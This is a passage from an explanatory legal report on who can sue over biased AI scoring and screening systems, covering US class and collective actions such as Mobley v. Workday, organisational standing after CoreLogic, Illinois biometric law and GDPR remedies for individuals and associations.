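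The Court held in *TransUnion* that every class member needs standing to receive individual damages. It did not decide whether a judge must check this before certifying the class. The timing matters because certification greatly increases what a defendant could lose, and most certified cases settle before any member has to prove anything.

In *Laboratory Corporation of America Holdings v. Davis*, the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a federal court can certify a damages class that includes uninjured members. Blind patients had sued Labcorp, a medical testing company, because they could not use its touchscreen check-in kiosks. They sought at least $4,000 for each violation of a California statute. Labcorp objected that many blind patients preferred to check in at the desk and so had not been injured. In June 2025, after hearing argument, the Court dismissed the case without deciding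 it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, the only dissenter, would have held that federal courts cannot certify such a class, because its size can force a company to settle.

The dismissal left the appeals courts divided over how to treat classes that include uninjured people. In 2018 the First Circuit rejected a class of drug buyers because about 10% had suffered no injury and only individual hearings could have identified them. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit upheld a refusal to certify a class of railway customers in which 12.7% appeared to be uninjured. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and therefore many AI companies, set no maximum in a 2022 case about tuna prices. It upheld the class although the defendants' expert thought that 28% of the buyers might not have been overcharged. It said the judge should ask whether identifying the uninjured members would dominate the case.

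In a class action over a biased AI system, the share of class members who are uninjured depends on how the court defines the injury. If the injury is a lost place, 500 of the 700 rejected applicants, or about 71%, are uninjured, but if it is unequal competition, none are. Plaintiffs therefore have good reason to argue for the second definition, although it may entitle them only to a change in the system and not to the value of the lost places.

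### *Mobley v. Workday*

The largest test of these ideas so far is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to receive and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used the software. Some of the rejections allegedly arrived within hours (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

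Mobley sued the provider, Workday, rather than the many employers that had rejected him. Workday replied that its customers made the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the Northern District of California, dismissed the claim that Workday had intended to discriminate but allowed the disparate impact claims to continue. She held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was the employers' agent because they had delegated to its tools some of the work of rejecting applicants and advancing others.

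Mobley then asked to notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join his age claim. The federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act uses collective actions rather than Rule 23 classes. People must opt in to a collective, and its members must be "similarly situated". Judges in the Ninth Circuit usually consider that requirement twice, first on the allegations and again after the parties have exchanged evidence. Approval at the first stage only allows notices to be sent to potential members.

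The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), issued by Judge Lin on 16 May, covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform from 24 September 2020 onwards and were "denied employment recommendations". Applicants meet that last condition if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and Workday either passed the result to the employer or rejected them automatically. One disputed tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and reports a match such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Someone with a "low" score could qualify, but Lin left the two sides to work out the cutoff.

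The definition excludes applicants whom an employer screened only by its own criteria. Lin reasoned that if Workday only applied a rule the employer had chosen, the software would be no different from a spreadsheet, and the employer alone would be responsible.

Workday objected that the applicants differed in their qualifications, how many jobs they had applied for and how often they had failed. Lin held that they were alike in the way that mattered, because all of them had allegedly had "to compete on unequal footing". Statistics could show whether the AI disadvantages older applicants as a group. She distinguished that question from what each person had lost, which the court could leave until after a first trial on liability and an injunction.

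A common question can be easier to show when a single AI system causes the harm than when human prejudice does. The *Wal-Mart* employees failed partly because thousands of managers had made separate decisions with no common method. But the Supreme Court accepted in the same case that a biased test given to every applicant would supply a common question, and Lin cited that passage.

Lin's order applies the equal-footing rule, so applicants seeking an injunction need to show only that the AI denied them the chance to compete equally and that they intend to apply through Workday again. They do not have to be qualified for the job. Lin acknowledged that qualifications could affect standing to claim damages, and that a few members might have standing for neither remedy because they had no loss to claim and no plans to apply again. At this early stage, she did not see that as a reason to withhold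 notice.

Lin's analysis has not yet faced a serious challenge. Workday had told the court that it was not disputing the members' standing at that point, and Lin addressed standing only to remove any doubt. The standing cases she relied on concerned public bodies, such as a city, a state university and the State Department. A higher court might agree that a private company's software can impose the same kind of barrier, but defendants could cite *TransUnion* to argue that the barrier must also resemble a traditional harm.

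Workday also argued that the collective would be too big. It said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software during the period, so notices might go to hundreds of millions of people. But many people submit more than one application, and Mobley alone submitted more than 100 of those counted. The total also includes applications from younger people and applications to employers that never turned on the AI features. Lin called it a rough estimate that ignored the limits in her definition of the collective, and wrote that "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice."

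In March 2026, HR Dive reported, Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination statute does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have accepted that argument. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with them, the applicants would lose their federal age claim for lack of a cause of action, even if they had standing. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's case record, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

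In May, a magistrate judge refused the applicants' request for the results of Workday's own bias tests, which might have shown whether older applicants did worse. The judge found that attorney-client privilege protected the results because Workday's lawyers had curated the data and used the results in their work, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. The applicants could still try to prove a disparity from other records, but they would have to do the analysis themselves.

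On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination statute to proceed. Workday had argued that the plaintiffs had not connected its conduct to California, but Lin found it enough that they alleged Workday designs, controls and runs its screening tools from its headquarters in the state. Lin rejected a new claim of bias against Asian Americans, but only because the plaintiff had not obtained permission to add it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood write in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that companies that run hiring tools from California may now face claims under its law from applicants who live and apply for jobs elsewhere. Lin also confirmed that the statute makes Workday liable for its own part in the screening, so the applicants do not first have to prove that an employer broke the law.

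In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes under Rule 23, alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Their filing, as Dayton's BIN 1340 reported, cited a Workday witness who said there were more than 356 million applications and more than 27 million job offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. At that rate, the lost-chance formula would put a typical rejected applicant's chance of an offer at no more than about 8%, which helps explain why the plaintiffs rely on unequal competition instead of particular lost jobs.

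On 10 November, Workday opposed the classes and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's filings. Workday argues that for most of these people there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. It also denies that there is a single system to challenge. Two companies built the three features in dispute and trained them on different data, and each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

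The first argument raises the same problem as *Kisting-Leung* on a much larger scale. Applicants know which employers rejected them but not which of those employers had enabled an AI feature. Workday's records contain some of the missing evidence. In 2025 Workday told Lin that it could see which customers had enabled AI features and, with those customers' consent, what score Candidate Skills Match had given an applicant. If there is no evidence that the AI scored a person, it may never have done so, or nobody may have matched that person to the records yet.

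Workday also disputes traceability, saying that the plaintiffs' statements to the court describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But most job applications fail, so applicants would report mainly rejections from both groups even if the AI made their chances noticeably worse. Comparing success rates for similar applicants would be more informative. Workday says, however, that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation. If that is right, the applicants have a theory of shared injury but may lack the statistics to prove it for age.

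Lin will also have to decide whether the plaintiffs' lawyers can represent such a large class. In January 2026 she said the evidence suggested that the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360. She has scheduled a hearing on both of Workday's November filings for 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members will have to pursue their age claims individually, each bearing the cost of showing that Workday's AI assessed them.

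## When can US organisations sue, and do state courts admit more of them?

To sue in federal court, an organisation must show an injury to itself (organisational standing) or to at least one of its members (associational standing). A housing charity or trade union that hears from hundreds of rejected applicants may notice a pattern that no applicant could see from her own rejections, but noticing it does not give the organisation standing.

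### When spending counts as an injury

Havens Realty ran two apartment complexes near Richmond, Virginia. HOME, a fair housing group, suspected the company of steering Black and white renters to different buildings, so testers posed as renters to compare the answers they received. Staff told Sylvia Coleman, a Black tester, that nothing was available, but told Kent Willis, a white tester, about vacancies.

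In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court held that Coleman, a tester, could sue even though she had not wanted an apartment. The Fair Housing Act forbids falsely telling anyone, because of race, that a home is unavailable, and Havens had done this to her. Willis, another tester, had been told the truth, so he had no injury as a tester.

The Court also let HOME sue on its own behalf. HOME gave advice and referrals to low- and moderate-income people looking for homes. It alleged that the steering had frustrated this work and forced it to spend money identifying and counteracting the practice. The Court held that HOME had suffered an injury in fact if the steering had "perceptibly impaired" its services.

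In *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit describes how lower courts built on that ruling. The court itself had come to accept that an organisation had standing whenever a practice frustrated its mission and it diverted resources in response, a test almost any active campaign group could meet.

The Supreme Court rejected this reading in *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, the 2024 case in which doctors and four medical associations tried to restrict an abortion drug. The associations had paid for their own studies of the drug, petitioned the Food and Drug Administration and run public education campaigns. The Court held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against a practice. Otherwise, any group could challenge almost any federal policy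 after spending a single dollar to oppose it.

The Court did not overrule *Havens*, but it called it "an unusual case" and warned lower courts not to extend it. It explained that HOME ran a counselling service as well as campaigning, and that false information had harmed that service much as defective goods harm the shop that buys them.

### *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic*

The Second Circuit applied that warning to tenant screening on 20 February 2026, in a case against the company now called SafeRent. The case concerned CrimSAFE, a product that searches for applicants' criminal records in a database covering more than 800 jurisdictions.

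CrimSAFE checks criminal records against criteria each landlord sets, and does not calculate a score. The landlord chooses which types of offence to search for, how serious they must be, whether to include charges that have not led to a conviction, and how far back to look, up to 99 years for convictions and seven years for charges. If the software finds a matching record, it sends a report with a "lease decision" based on those criteria. The landlord also writes the message that goes with a match and decides which employees can see the details.

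In April 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a larger apartment in her building in Windham, Connecticut, so that her son Mikhail, who had a severe brain injury, could live with her. The property manager, WinnResidential, ran his name through CrimSAFE, which returned "Record(s) Found", and turned him down. Arroyo did not learn until December that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. The charge was withdrawn the following spring. In June 2017, ten days after a hearing before the state's human rights commission, WinnResidential let Mikhail move in.

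Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, which had helped her with the dispute, sued CoreLogic in April 2018. Their main argument was disparate impact. According to the Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog's *No disparate impact liability against third-party criminal screening company servicing apartment building* (2026), police arrest Hispanic people at a higher rate than white people, so a search that includes arrests will exclude more of them. Arroyo brought this claim for Hispanic applicants. The centre also brought it for Black applicants, whom the Arroyos could not represent because they are not Black themselves.

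The trial judge ruled in 2020 that the centre had standing, and CoreLogic did not contest the point at the ten-day trial, held without a jury. A former director of the centre testified about its "diversion logs", which recorded the resources it had spent on criminal record screening, and about the activities it had given up. In July 2023 the judge rejected the discrimination claims because CoreLogic had not made housing unavailable to anyone.

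The Supreme Court had decided *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* by the time the appeal reached oral argument in November 2024. CoreLogic had not raised standing at trial, but this made no difference because parties cannot waive it. When the judges asked the centre to identify its injuries, its lawyer named "frustration of mission and diversion of resources", the theory that the Supreme Court had just rejected. The centre complained that it could have offered more evidence at trial, but conceded that it would have been the same kind of evidence. The Second Circuit held that the centre's work consisted of advocacy and information, unlike HOME's counselling service, and that choosing to spend money responding to CoreLogic was not an injury.

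Five months after the argument, the centre had tried to withdraw its claims. The judges refused, noting that other courts had stopped parties from dropping an appeal to avoid an unfavourable precedent. The ruling now binds federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. It also set aside the trial court's decision on the centre's claim, so almost eight years of litigation ended without a valid ruling on whether CrimSAFE discriminated against Black applicants.

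The court's account of the centre's work is open to question. The centre had also alleged that it diverted resources to help people it suspected had lost housing because of CoreLogic, and it had telephoned the company on Arroyo's behalf. That resembles HOME's counselling more than a publicity campaign. But the centre presented this help as another use of its budget and did not show that CrimSAFE had made its services less effective.

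### Why Arroyo lost as well

Arroyo's problem was proving causation. The trial judge had asked whether the Fair Housing Act applied to CoreLogic at all, but the appeals court disagreed with that approach because the Act does not exclude any type of defendant. A screening company can be liable if it causes a denial of housing, but the plaintiff must prove a "direct relation" between the company's conduct and the harm. Courts usually consider only the first step in the chain of events after that conduct.

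After CoreLogic supplied the software, WinnResidential set the search criteria, hid the full report from on-site staff and rejected Mikhail's application. The default message instructed landlords to check that the records applied to the applicant and to follow their own policies. An employee who could not see the record told Arroyo only that the answer was no.

Arroyo argued that it should be enough that CrimSAFE made housing harder to get. The court replied that countless actions do that and the Act does not provide a remedy for all of them. She also argued that CoreLogic could have left old records and mere charges out of its database. But federal law allows companies to report charges for up to seven years, and the court would not make CoreLogic liable for supplying lawful information that a landlord might misuse.

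Finally, she argued that WinnResidential had acted as a "cat's paw", a decision-maker that merely carries out someone else's bias. In an employment case, a company can be liable if a manager fires someone because of a prejudiced supervisor's false report. The court rejected the comparison because CoreLogic had supplied accurate information and the screening policy was WinnResidential's own.

That last point limits how far the ruling applies to AI. Unlike CrimSAFE's search criteria, the score in Mary Louis's case was SafeRent's own design. A provider that designs the criteria itself will find it harder to argue that the policy belongs to its customer than one that lets customers configure everything, even if those customers pay little attention. WinnResidential, for example, had told the state commission that it did not know the details behind such rejections because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's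 reports.

Arroyo also lost the $1,000 and punitive damages that the trial judge had ordered CoreLogic to pay for obstructing her request for Mikhail's file. The company had demanded a power of attorney, which Mikhail was legally unable to give. The appeals court reversed the award because Arroyo never sent a valid copy of the document proving her authority, even after CoreLogic explained what was wrong. But the court accepted that she had standing to bring this claim, since seeing the file earlier would have helped her get the shoplifting charge dismissed sooner.

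### What evidence of impaired services might be enough

An organisation's safest evidence after these rulings is of damage to work it was already doing. Suppose a charity's housing advisers normally find homes for 20 clients a month. After local landlords start using a new score, the same number of advisers find homes for only 12, and the charity's records show more hours spent on each client and more refusals that mention the score. The charity could use these facts to show damage to its service, but the cost of a report criticising the score would not add to that evidence.

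The landlord would probably reply that rents had risen or that fewer homes were available. If the charity has enough clients, it could answer by comparing its results with landlords who use the score to its results with landlords who don't. Its case would also be stronger if the system had given the charity itself false information. For example, if a letting agent's chatbot wrongly told the charity's housing advisers that no apartments were available, the facts would be close to those of *Havens*.

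The Somerville charity made this kind of claim in Mary Louis's case, over the extra staff time it spent on clients with low scores. No court reconsidered the claim after the Supreme Court narrowed *Havens*. Another judge might call the extra hours a spending choice, as the Second Circuit did with the Connecticut centre's help for individuals. The charity would answer that helping clients find homes was its ordinary work and that the score had made that work more expensive.

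### Suing on behalf of members

An organisation can sue on behalf of its members without having been injured itself. The Supreme Court set out the usual test in *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977). At least one member must have standing to sue individually, and the interests at stake must be germane (relevant) to the organisation's purpose. Neither the claim nor the remedy may require individual members to take part in the case.

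The last condition normally prevents an organisation from claiming damages for its members, because each member would have to prove a loss. It is much less of an obstacle to an injunction, so a union could ask a court to stop the biased training scheme without showing which of its members would have won the 200 lost places.

But the union could not rely on the statistics alone to show that one of its members was injured. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), environmental groups challenged rules on the sale of timber from national forests. The majority held that the groups had to identify a member who faced harm, unless the practice affected all of their members. A probability that some of their hundreds of thousands of members would visit an affected forest was not enough, although the dissenting judges thought such a visit almost certain.

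A union challenging the training scheme could meet this requirement by arguing that applicants competed on unequal terms, rather than that they lost places. Any member of group B who applied and plans to apply again would be enough.

Many charities cannot use associational standing because they have clients instead of members. The Supreme Court let the Washington apple commission sue without formal members because apple growers elected its commissioners and paid for its work. People who receive free advice from a housing charity seldom have such control. Associational standing may not be secure even for membership bodies, since Justice Thomas wrote separately in *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* to question whether Article III allows it.

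### The unions' challenge to AI monitoring

Three unions, the United Auto Workers (UAW), the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers, are relying on both kinds of standing. On 16 October 2025 they sued the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies in a federal court in Manhattan. EFF, a digital rights group that helps to represent them, says in *United Auto Workers v. U.S. Department of State* (2025) that the government uses AI and other automated tools to monitor the social media accounts of visa holders and permanent residents. The unions say the aim is to find and punish people who express views the government dislikes, and that this violates the First Amendment and the statute that governs federal agencies.

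The government's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York, 2026) disputed the injuries to individual members, their relevance to the unions' purposes, and the injuries to the unions themselves. It also argued that immigration law barred the suit.

According to EFF's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the government treated the case as a challenge to future enforcement and said that no member faced a sufficiently imminent threat. The government also denied that it was monitoring all of the unions' members. It did not contest the last part of the *Hunt* test.

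The Supreme Court's ruling in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) shows why this was a real risk for the unions. People who objected to the US Army's surveillance of political activity said that the existence of the surveillance discouraged them from speaking freely. The Court held that this "chilling effect" was not enough to sue without a specific present harm or threat of future harm.

The unions replied that their members were already suffering harm. They described the experiences of 23 members and said hundreds more had suffered similar injuries. Some members had applied to renew a visa or for another immigration benefit, so officials would review their posts. These members had already had to make their accounts public. The unions also cited dozens of government statements about the programme. The plaintiffs in *Thele* had nothing comparable. Unlike Cigna, the government offered no evidence to support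 its denial, so the judge had to accept the unions' plausible allegations at this stage.

For their own standing, the unions argued that frightened members and potential members were harder to recruit, organise and involve in union activities. They also said that the programme had forced them into "necessary and unavoidable" spending. They filed this brief two months after *CoreLogic*, which bound the court in Manhattan, so they needed to show more than a decision to campaign against the monitoring. Recruiting and organising workers had been their main activity long before the monitoring began.

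On 4 May 2026 the unions cited *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* to the judge, five days after the Supreme Court decided it. First Choice, a group of anti-abortion pregnancy centres, had gone to federal court over a demand from New Jersey's attorney general for information about its donors. The unions argued that the decision supported their standing (Smith, 2026, *Unions Say High Court Backs Standing In AI Surveillance Suit*). The cases are similar because donors who fear exposure, like visa holders who fear deportation, may withdraw from an organisation before the government takes any action against them. However, First Choice had received a written demand addressed to it, whereas the unions were challenging a general programme.

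On 1 October 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein held that the unions had both organisational and associational standing and refused to dismiss the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *International Union v. United States Department of State*. The unions have not yet had to prove their allegations about whose accounts the government's systems examine.

### State courts and the District of Columbia

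Article III applies only to federal courts. Each state decides who may sue in its own courts, and those courts can hear many claims under federal statutes as well as claims under state law. Justice Thomas pointed out in his *TransUnion* dissent that the majority's ruling might do the company little good, because class members who could not sue in federal court over their unsent terrorist alerts might still be able to bring the same claims in state court.

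Whether state courts are more open than federal courts depends on the state. In *Limon v. Circle K* (2022), a California appeals court threw out a job applicant's claim under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act because he had not suffered a concrete injury. California's constitution has no equivalent of Article III, but the court read the state's own standing rules as requiring an injury for this type of claim.

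The District of Columbia lets organisations sue more readily than most states do. Its Consumer Protection Procedures Act allows a public interest organisation to sue over an unlawful trade practice on behalf of a consumer or a class of consumers. The consumers must be able to bring the claim themselves, and the organisation must have a "sufficient nexus" to their interests to represent them properly. The organisation does not need members or any consumer's authorisation to sue.

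The District's highest court interpreted this provision in *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Hormel Foods* (2021). The fund, an animal welfare group, claimed that Hormel misled shoppers by advertising certain meats as "natural". The trial judge ruled that the fund lacked standing, partly because its spending on the issue was not an injury. The highest court reversed, holding that the fund did not need an injury of its own. The District's courts generally follow Article III principles by choice, so its legislature can set a different rule. In 2011, the highest court had decided that an earlier version of the statute did not clearly set one, and the legislature then added the provision on public interest organisations.

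The Connecticut centre's problem would not arise under this rule. For example, a group could challenge a chatbot that misleads customers without showing that the chatbot had disrupted the group's services. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, has used the statute to sue Meta over how it distributes college advertisements. But the statute protects consumers, so it is a poor fit for challenging a hiring tool. The organisation must still prove that the trade practice is unlawful.

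### Why a case may return from federal court

A company sued in a state or District court can often move the case to federal court (removal). One common ground is that the two sides come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. But the company must then show that the federal court has the power to hear the case, including that the plaintiff has standing under Article III. If the plaintiff lacks standing, federal law requires the judge to send the case back (remand it) instead of dismissing it.

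The company therefore argues that its practice injured the plaintiff, and the plaintiff denies it, which reverses their usual positions. An organisation suing under the District's statute can say that it represents consumers and has suffered no harm itself. Groups that seek only an injunction can also argue that too little money is at stake for federal jurisdiction. Federal judges in the District have often divided the cost of complying with an injunction among all the consumers who would benefit, which can leave far less than $75,000 for each.

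Plaintiffs can use this rule deliberately, as in *Thornley v. Clearview AI* (2021). Clearview had collected billions of photographs from the internet to build a facial recognition system, and Melissa Thornley sued it in an Illinois court for profiting from people's facial data. She limited the proposed class to people who had suffered no injury beyond the breach of the statute. Clearview moved the case to federal court, but the Seventh Circuit agreed that the class lacked federal standing and sent the case back to the Illinois court, where the breach alone was enough to sue.

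### Illinois's biometric privacy law

Thornley relied on the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Before a company collects a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face, hand or eye, it must explain in writing what it is collecting and why, and get written consent. The Act lets any "person aggrieved" by a breach sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly.

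In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a breach of a person's legal right is enough to make them "aggrieved", even without actual harm. A theme park had scanned the thumb of Stacy Rosenbach's 14-year-old son for his season pass without giving the required information or obtaining written consent. Six Flags argued that he had suffered no actual harm. The court reasoned that people cannot replace a fingerprint as they can a password, so waiting until someone misused the data would defeat the law's purpose of preventing harm.

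This makes a harm that affects millions of people much easier to challenge, because each person can show that they didn't consent without having to prove any consequence. Organisations have benefited too. The American Civil Liberties Union and several local groups, including one that supports survivors of sexual violence, sued Clearview in an Illinois court on behalf of the people they represent or serve. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed not to sell access to its face database to most private companies in the United States.

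The fixed payments could also add up to very large sums. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company breaks the law each time it scans someone without consent. White Castle, a restaurant chain whose employees scanned a finger to use its computers, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 people. The court suggested that the legislature revisit the issue. In August 2024, Illinois amended the Act so that a person can recover only once from a company that repeatedly collects the same data by the same method. The amendment reduced the value of each claim but did not change the rule in *Rosenbach*.

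The Act also exempts some organisations, such as many banks and government contractors. It covers only biometric data, so it would not have helped Mary Louis, whose rental score came from her credit history and other records. Few other states have copied the Act's right to sue. Texas, for example, leaves enforcement of its biometric law to the state attorney general.

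## What can an affected person, or a body acting for one, do under EU data protection and AI law?

The GDPR protects anyone whose personal data a company or public body processes, and scoring a person is a form of processing. If the employer with the training scheme were in the EU, all 2,000 applicants, including those it accepted, would have GDPR rights over their scores. They could go to a regulator or a court without first showing that they had lost a place because of the system.

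An affected person, or a body acting for one, would need to allege a breach of the GDPR, and a biased result is not always a breach. An employer might breach the GDPR by scoring people without a legal basis, using inaccurate data or failing to explain what it was doing. Article 22 also restricts decisions that a computer makes without real human involvement if they significantly affect someone. Bias against a protected group is mainly a matter for equality law, although it may also breach the GDPR's general duty to process data fairly.

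### What one person can do

A rejected job applicant could start by complaining under Article 77 of the GDPR to a supervisory authority, the national regulator for data protection. She can choose the authority where she lives, where she works or where the alleged infringement took place. Article 78 lets her go to court if the authority rejects her complaint or fails to respond to it. The employer can also use Article 78 to challenge a decision against it.

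Article 79 lets her sue the employer directly, without complaining to the authority first. She can normally do so in the country where she lives, even if the company is based elsewhere in the EU. If a court in another member state is already hearing a case about the same processing, Article 81 allows the second court to pause its own case. Article 82 covers compensation.

A defendant under the GDPR must be a controller, which decides why and how to use the data, or a processor, which handles data for a controller. A provider that sells hiring software and never touches applicants' data is neither, so an applicant could not sue it under that law. A company that scores people from its own files is a controller. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under Article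 22 if a lender relies heavily on the score. Under that ruling, SafeRent would have gained little by arguing that it only supplied a score.

She can also ask for an explanation before deciding whether to sue. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The CJEU held in February 2025 that she was entitled to know, in terms she could understand, how the check had used her data to reach its result. A mathematical formula alone would not be enough. If the credit agency believed the answer would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the regulator or the court, which would decide how much CK could see.

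Suzanne Kisting-Leung and two other patients lost part of their case against Cigna because they had no records to contradict the company. A right like CK's might have got them some records, but it covers only the claimant's own data. An applicant who learns exactly how the employer calculated her score still does not know that the system selected 50% of one group and 30% of the other.

### Compensation without a financial loss

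From 2017, Austria's postal company, Österreichische Post, collected information about people's political leanings. An algorithm used social and demographic data to predict which parties' advertising might interest them, and it linked one man to a party he did not want to be associated with. The company never passed the prediction on. The man had not consented to any of this, and he claimed €1,000 for upset, loss of trust and a feeling of exposure.

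In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the CJEU held that compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR requires a breach of the regulation, damage, and a causal link between them. The damage need not be financial, and national courts may not require it to reach a certain level of seriousness. National courts set the amount of compensation under their own rules, provided that claimants can in practice obtain full compensation for the damage.

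TransUnion also held false terrorist alerts on 6,332 people in its own files. Their claims for damages failed in the United States because the company had not shared the alerts. Under the GDPR, someone in their position could recover damages if the company had broken the rules and learning about the alert had caused them real distress. People who never found out would have no distress to claim for, so keeping the alerts secret protects the company under both systems.

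The CJEU has since clarified what counts as non-material damage. In *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), it held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse is not damage, in a case where shop staff gave a customer's paperwork to the wrong person and recovered it within half an hour. In October 2024 it accepted that a temporary loss of control over personal data can qualify, and that an apology can sometimes be adequate compensation. The law firm Matheson covers both rulings in *CJEU publishes a flurry of GDPR related decisions*.

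In *Quirin Privatbank* (2025), a bank sent a message about a job applicant's salary demands to one of his former colleagues. The CJEU held that feelings such as worry or annoyance can count as damage if the claimant proves them and shows that the breach caused them. In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), the court accepted that refusing to show someone their data can lead to compensation, but also that a company may turn down even a first request if the person made it only to create a claim.

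None of this relieves the 700 rejected applicants of having to prove causation under Article 82, and each still has a 28.6% chance of having lost a place through the bias. National law may help. French courts, for instance, compensate people for a lost chance. Claims for distress are easier to prove individually because they depend on how the applicant reacted to unlawful scoring, not on what an unbiased system would have decided, so even some of the 300 successful applicants might have one.

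Damages are likely to be small. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for the mere loss of control over personal data after a leak of Facebook users' data. In *Quirin Privatbank*, the CJEU also held that the GDPR itself gave the applicant no right to an order forbidding the bank to repeat its breach. Member states may provide such a right, so whether a person can stop a scoring system from repeating a breach depends partly on where she sues.

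### Acting with a mandate or without one

Few people would go to court for €100, but Article 80 allows an organisation to do some of the work for them. The organisation must be a non-profit properly constituted under the law of a member state, have public interest objectives in its statutes, and be active in protecting people's data rights. A typical example is noyb, a Vienna-based group that specialises in data protection cases. A trade union that works on its members' data rights might also qualify, but a firm that funds claims for profit or a commercial auditor would not.

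Article 80(1) covers organisations that have a mandate, meaning that a data subject has authorised them to act. Article 80(2) lets member states admit organisations without one. The two paragraphs do not cover the same steps:

| Step | With a mandate | Without a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to a regulator (Article 77) | Yes | If national law allows |
| Court action against a regulator (Article 78) | Yes | If national law allows |
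| Court action against a company (Article 79) | Yes | If national law allows |
| Compensation (Article 82) | If national law allows | No |

The answer in the last row is "no" because Article 80(2) leaves out Article 82, and the GDPR's preamble confirms this. Consumers have a separate route to collective compensation under the Representative Actions Directive.

An organisation's power to act without a mandate (the right-hand column) matters most when people don't know about a harm, because nobody can authorise a complaint about a score they have never heard of. But each member state can decline to grant that power. France lets certain privacy associations, consumer associations and trade unions bring group actions over breaches of data protection law. Germany reached a similar result by relying on older consumer statutes instead of passing a new law, and the CJEU had to decide whether that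 was enough.

### The two Meta rulings

Facebook used to offer free games from other companies in an "App Center". A notice stated that by playing, users allowed the games company to obtain certain data about them and to post their scores and other information on their behalf. For one game, the notice also covered posting their status and photos. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) thought the notice did not meet the legal requirements for valid consent. It sued in 2012, according to heise online's *Associations may sue Meta for breach of information obligations*. It had no mandate and named no affected user.

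Two Berlin courts ruled for vzbv. But the GDPR began to apply in 2018, while the case was under way, and German law requires a claimant to keep its standing until the last appeal is over. The Federal Court of Justice thought vzbv was right about Facebook's conduct but was less sure that it could still sue, because German law let associations enforce data protection rules in general, whereas Article 80(2) refers to the rights of a data subject.

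In *Meta Platforms Ireland Limited v Bundesverband der Verbraucherzentralen und Verbraucherverbände* (2022), the CJEU held that the GDPR lets national law allow a consumer association, such as the German federation vzbv, to sue without a mandate from the people affected. A consumer association can meet the conditions in Article 80 because protecting consumers often involves protecting their data. It does not have to identify the people concerned in advance. Describing a category or group can be sufficient, because the GDPR covers people who are identifiable as well as those already identified. The association does not have to prove that anyone suffered harm, only claim that the processing is "liable to affect" the rights of identified or identifiable people.

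The court reasoned that an action by an association can prevent many infringements, which it could not do if the association had to wait for a particular person's rights to be infringed. The court also allowed national law to let associations bring these cases under consumer protection or unfair competition rules, as Germany's did.

Article 80(2) also requires the association to consider that someone's rights have been infringed "as a result of the processing". The Federal Court of Justice questioned whether Meta's alleged failure to provide information met this condition. A company has to provide that information before or when it collects the data, so the breach might have come before any processing. In its second *Meta Platforms Ireland* judgment (2024), the CJEU held that a failure to inform can qualify. People who do not know what a company will do with their data cannot give informed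 consent, and without valid consent the processing that follows may be unlawful.

The second judgment also held that the processing cannot be purely hypothetical. The plaintiffs in *Thele v. Google* alleged that Gemini could have read their messages, and a German association that alleged no more might also fail. But the association would only have to allege that Google was processing the messages of Gmail users as a group, whereas the American plaintiffs were expected to point to their own data. In March 2025, thirteen years after vzbv sued, the Federal Court of Justice ruled in its favour.

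An association using Article 80(2) needs neither members nor a victim, whereas *Summers* requires American groups that rely on associational standing to identify a member who faces harm. But the association can obtain only an order to stop the breach, and the national law it relies on may be narrow. The German statute in the Meta case protected consumers' data that businesses used for advertising, credit reporting, personality profiles and similar commercial purposes, a list that fits a rental score better than a score for a training scheme.

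### Competitors

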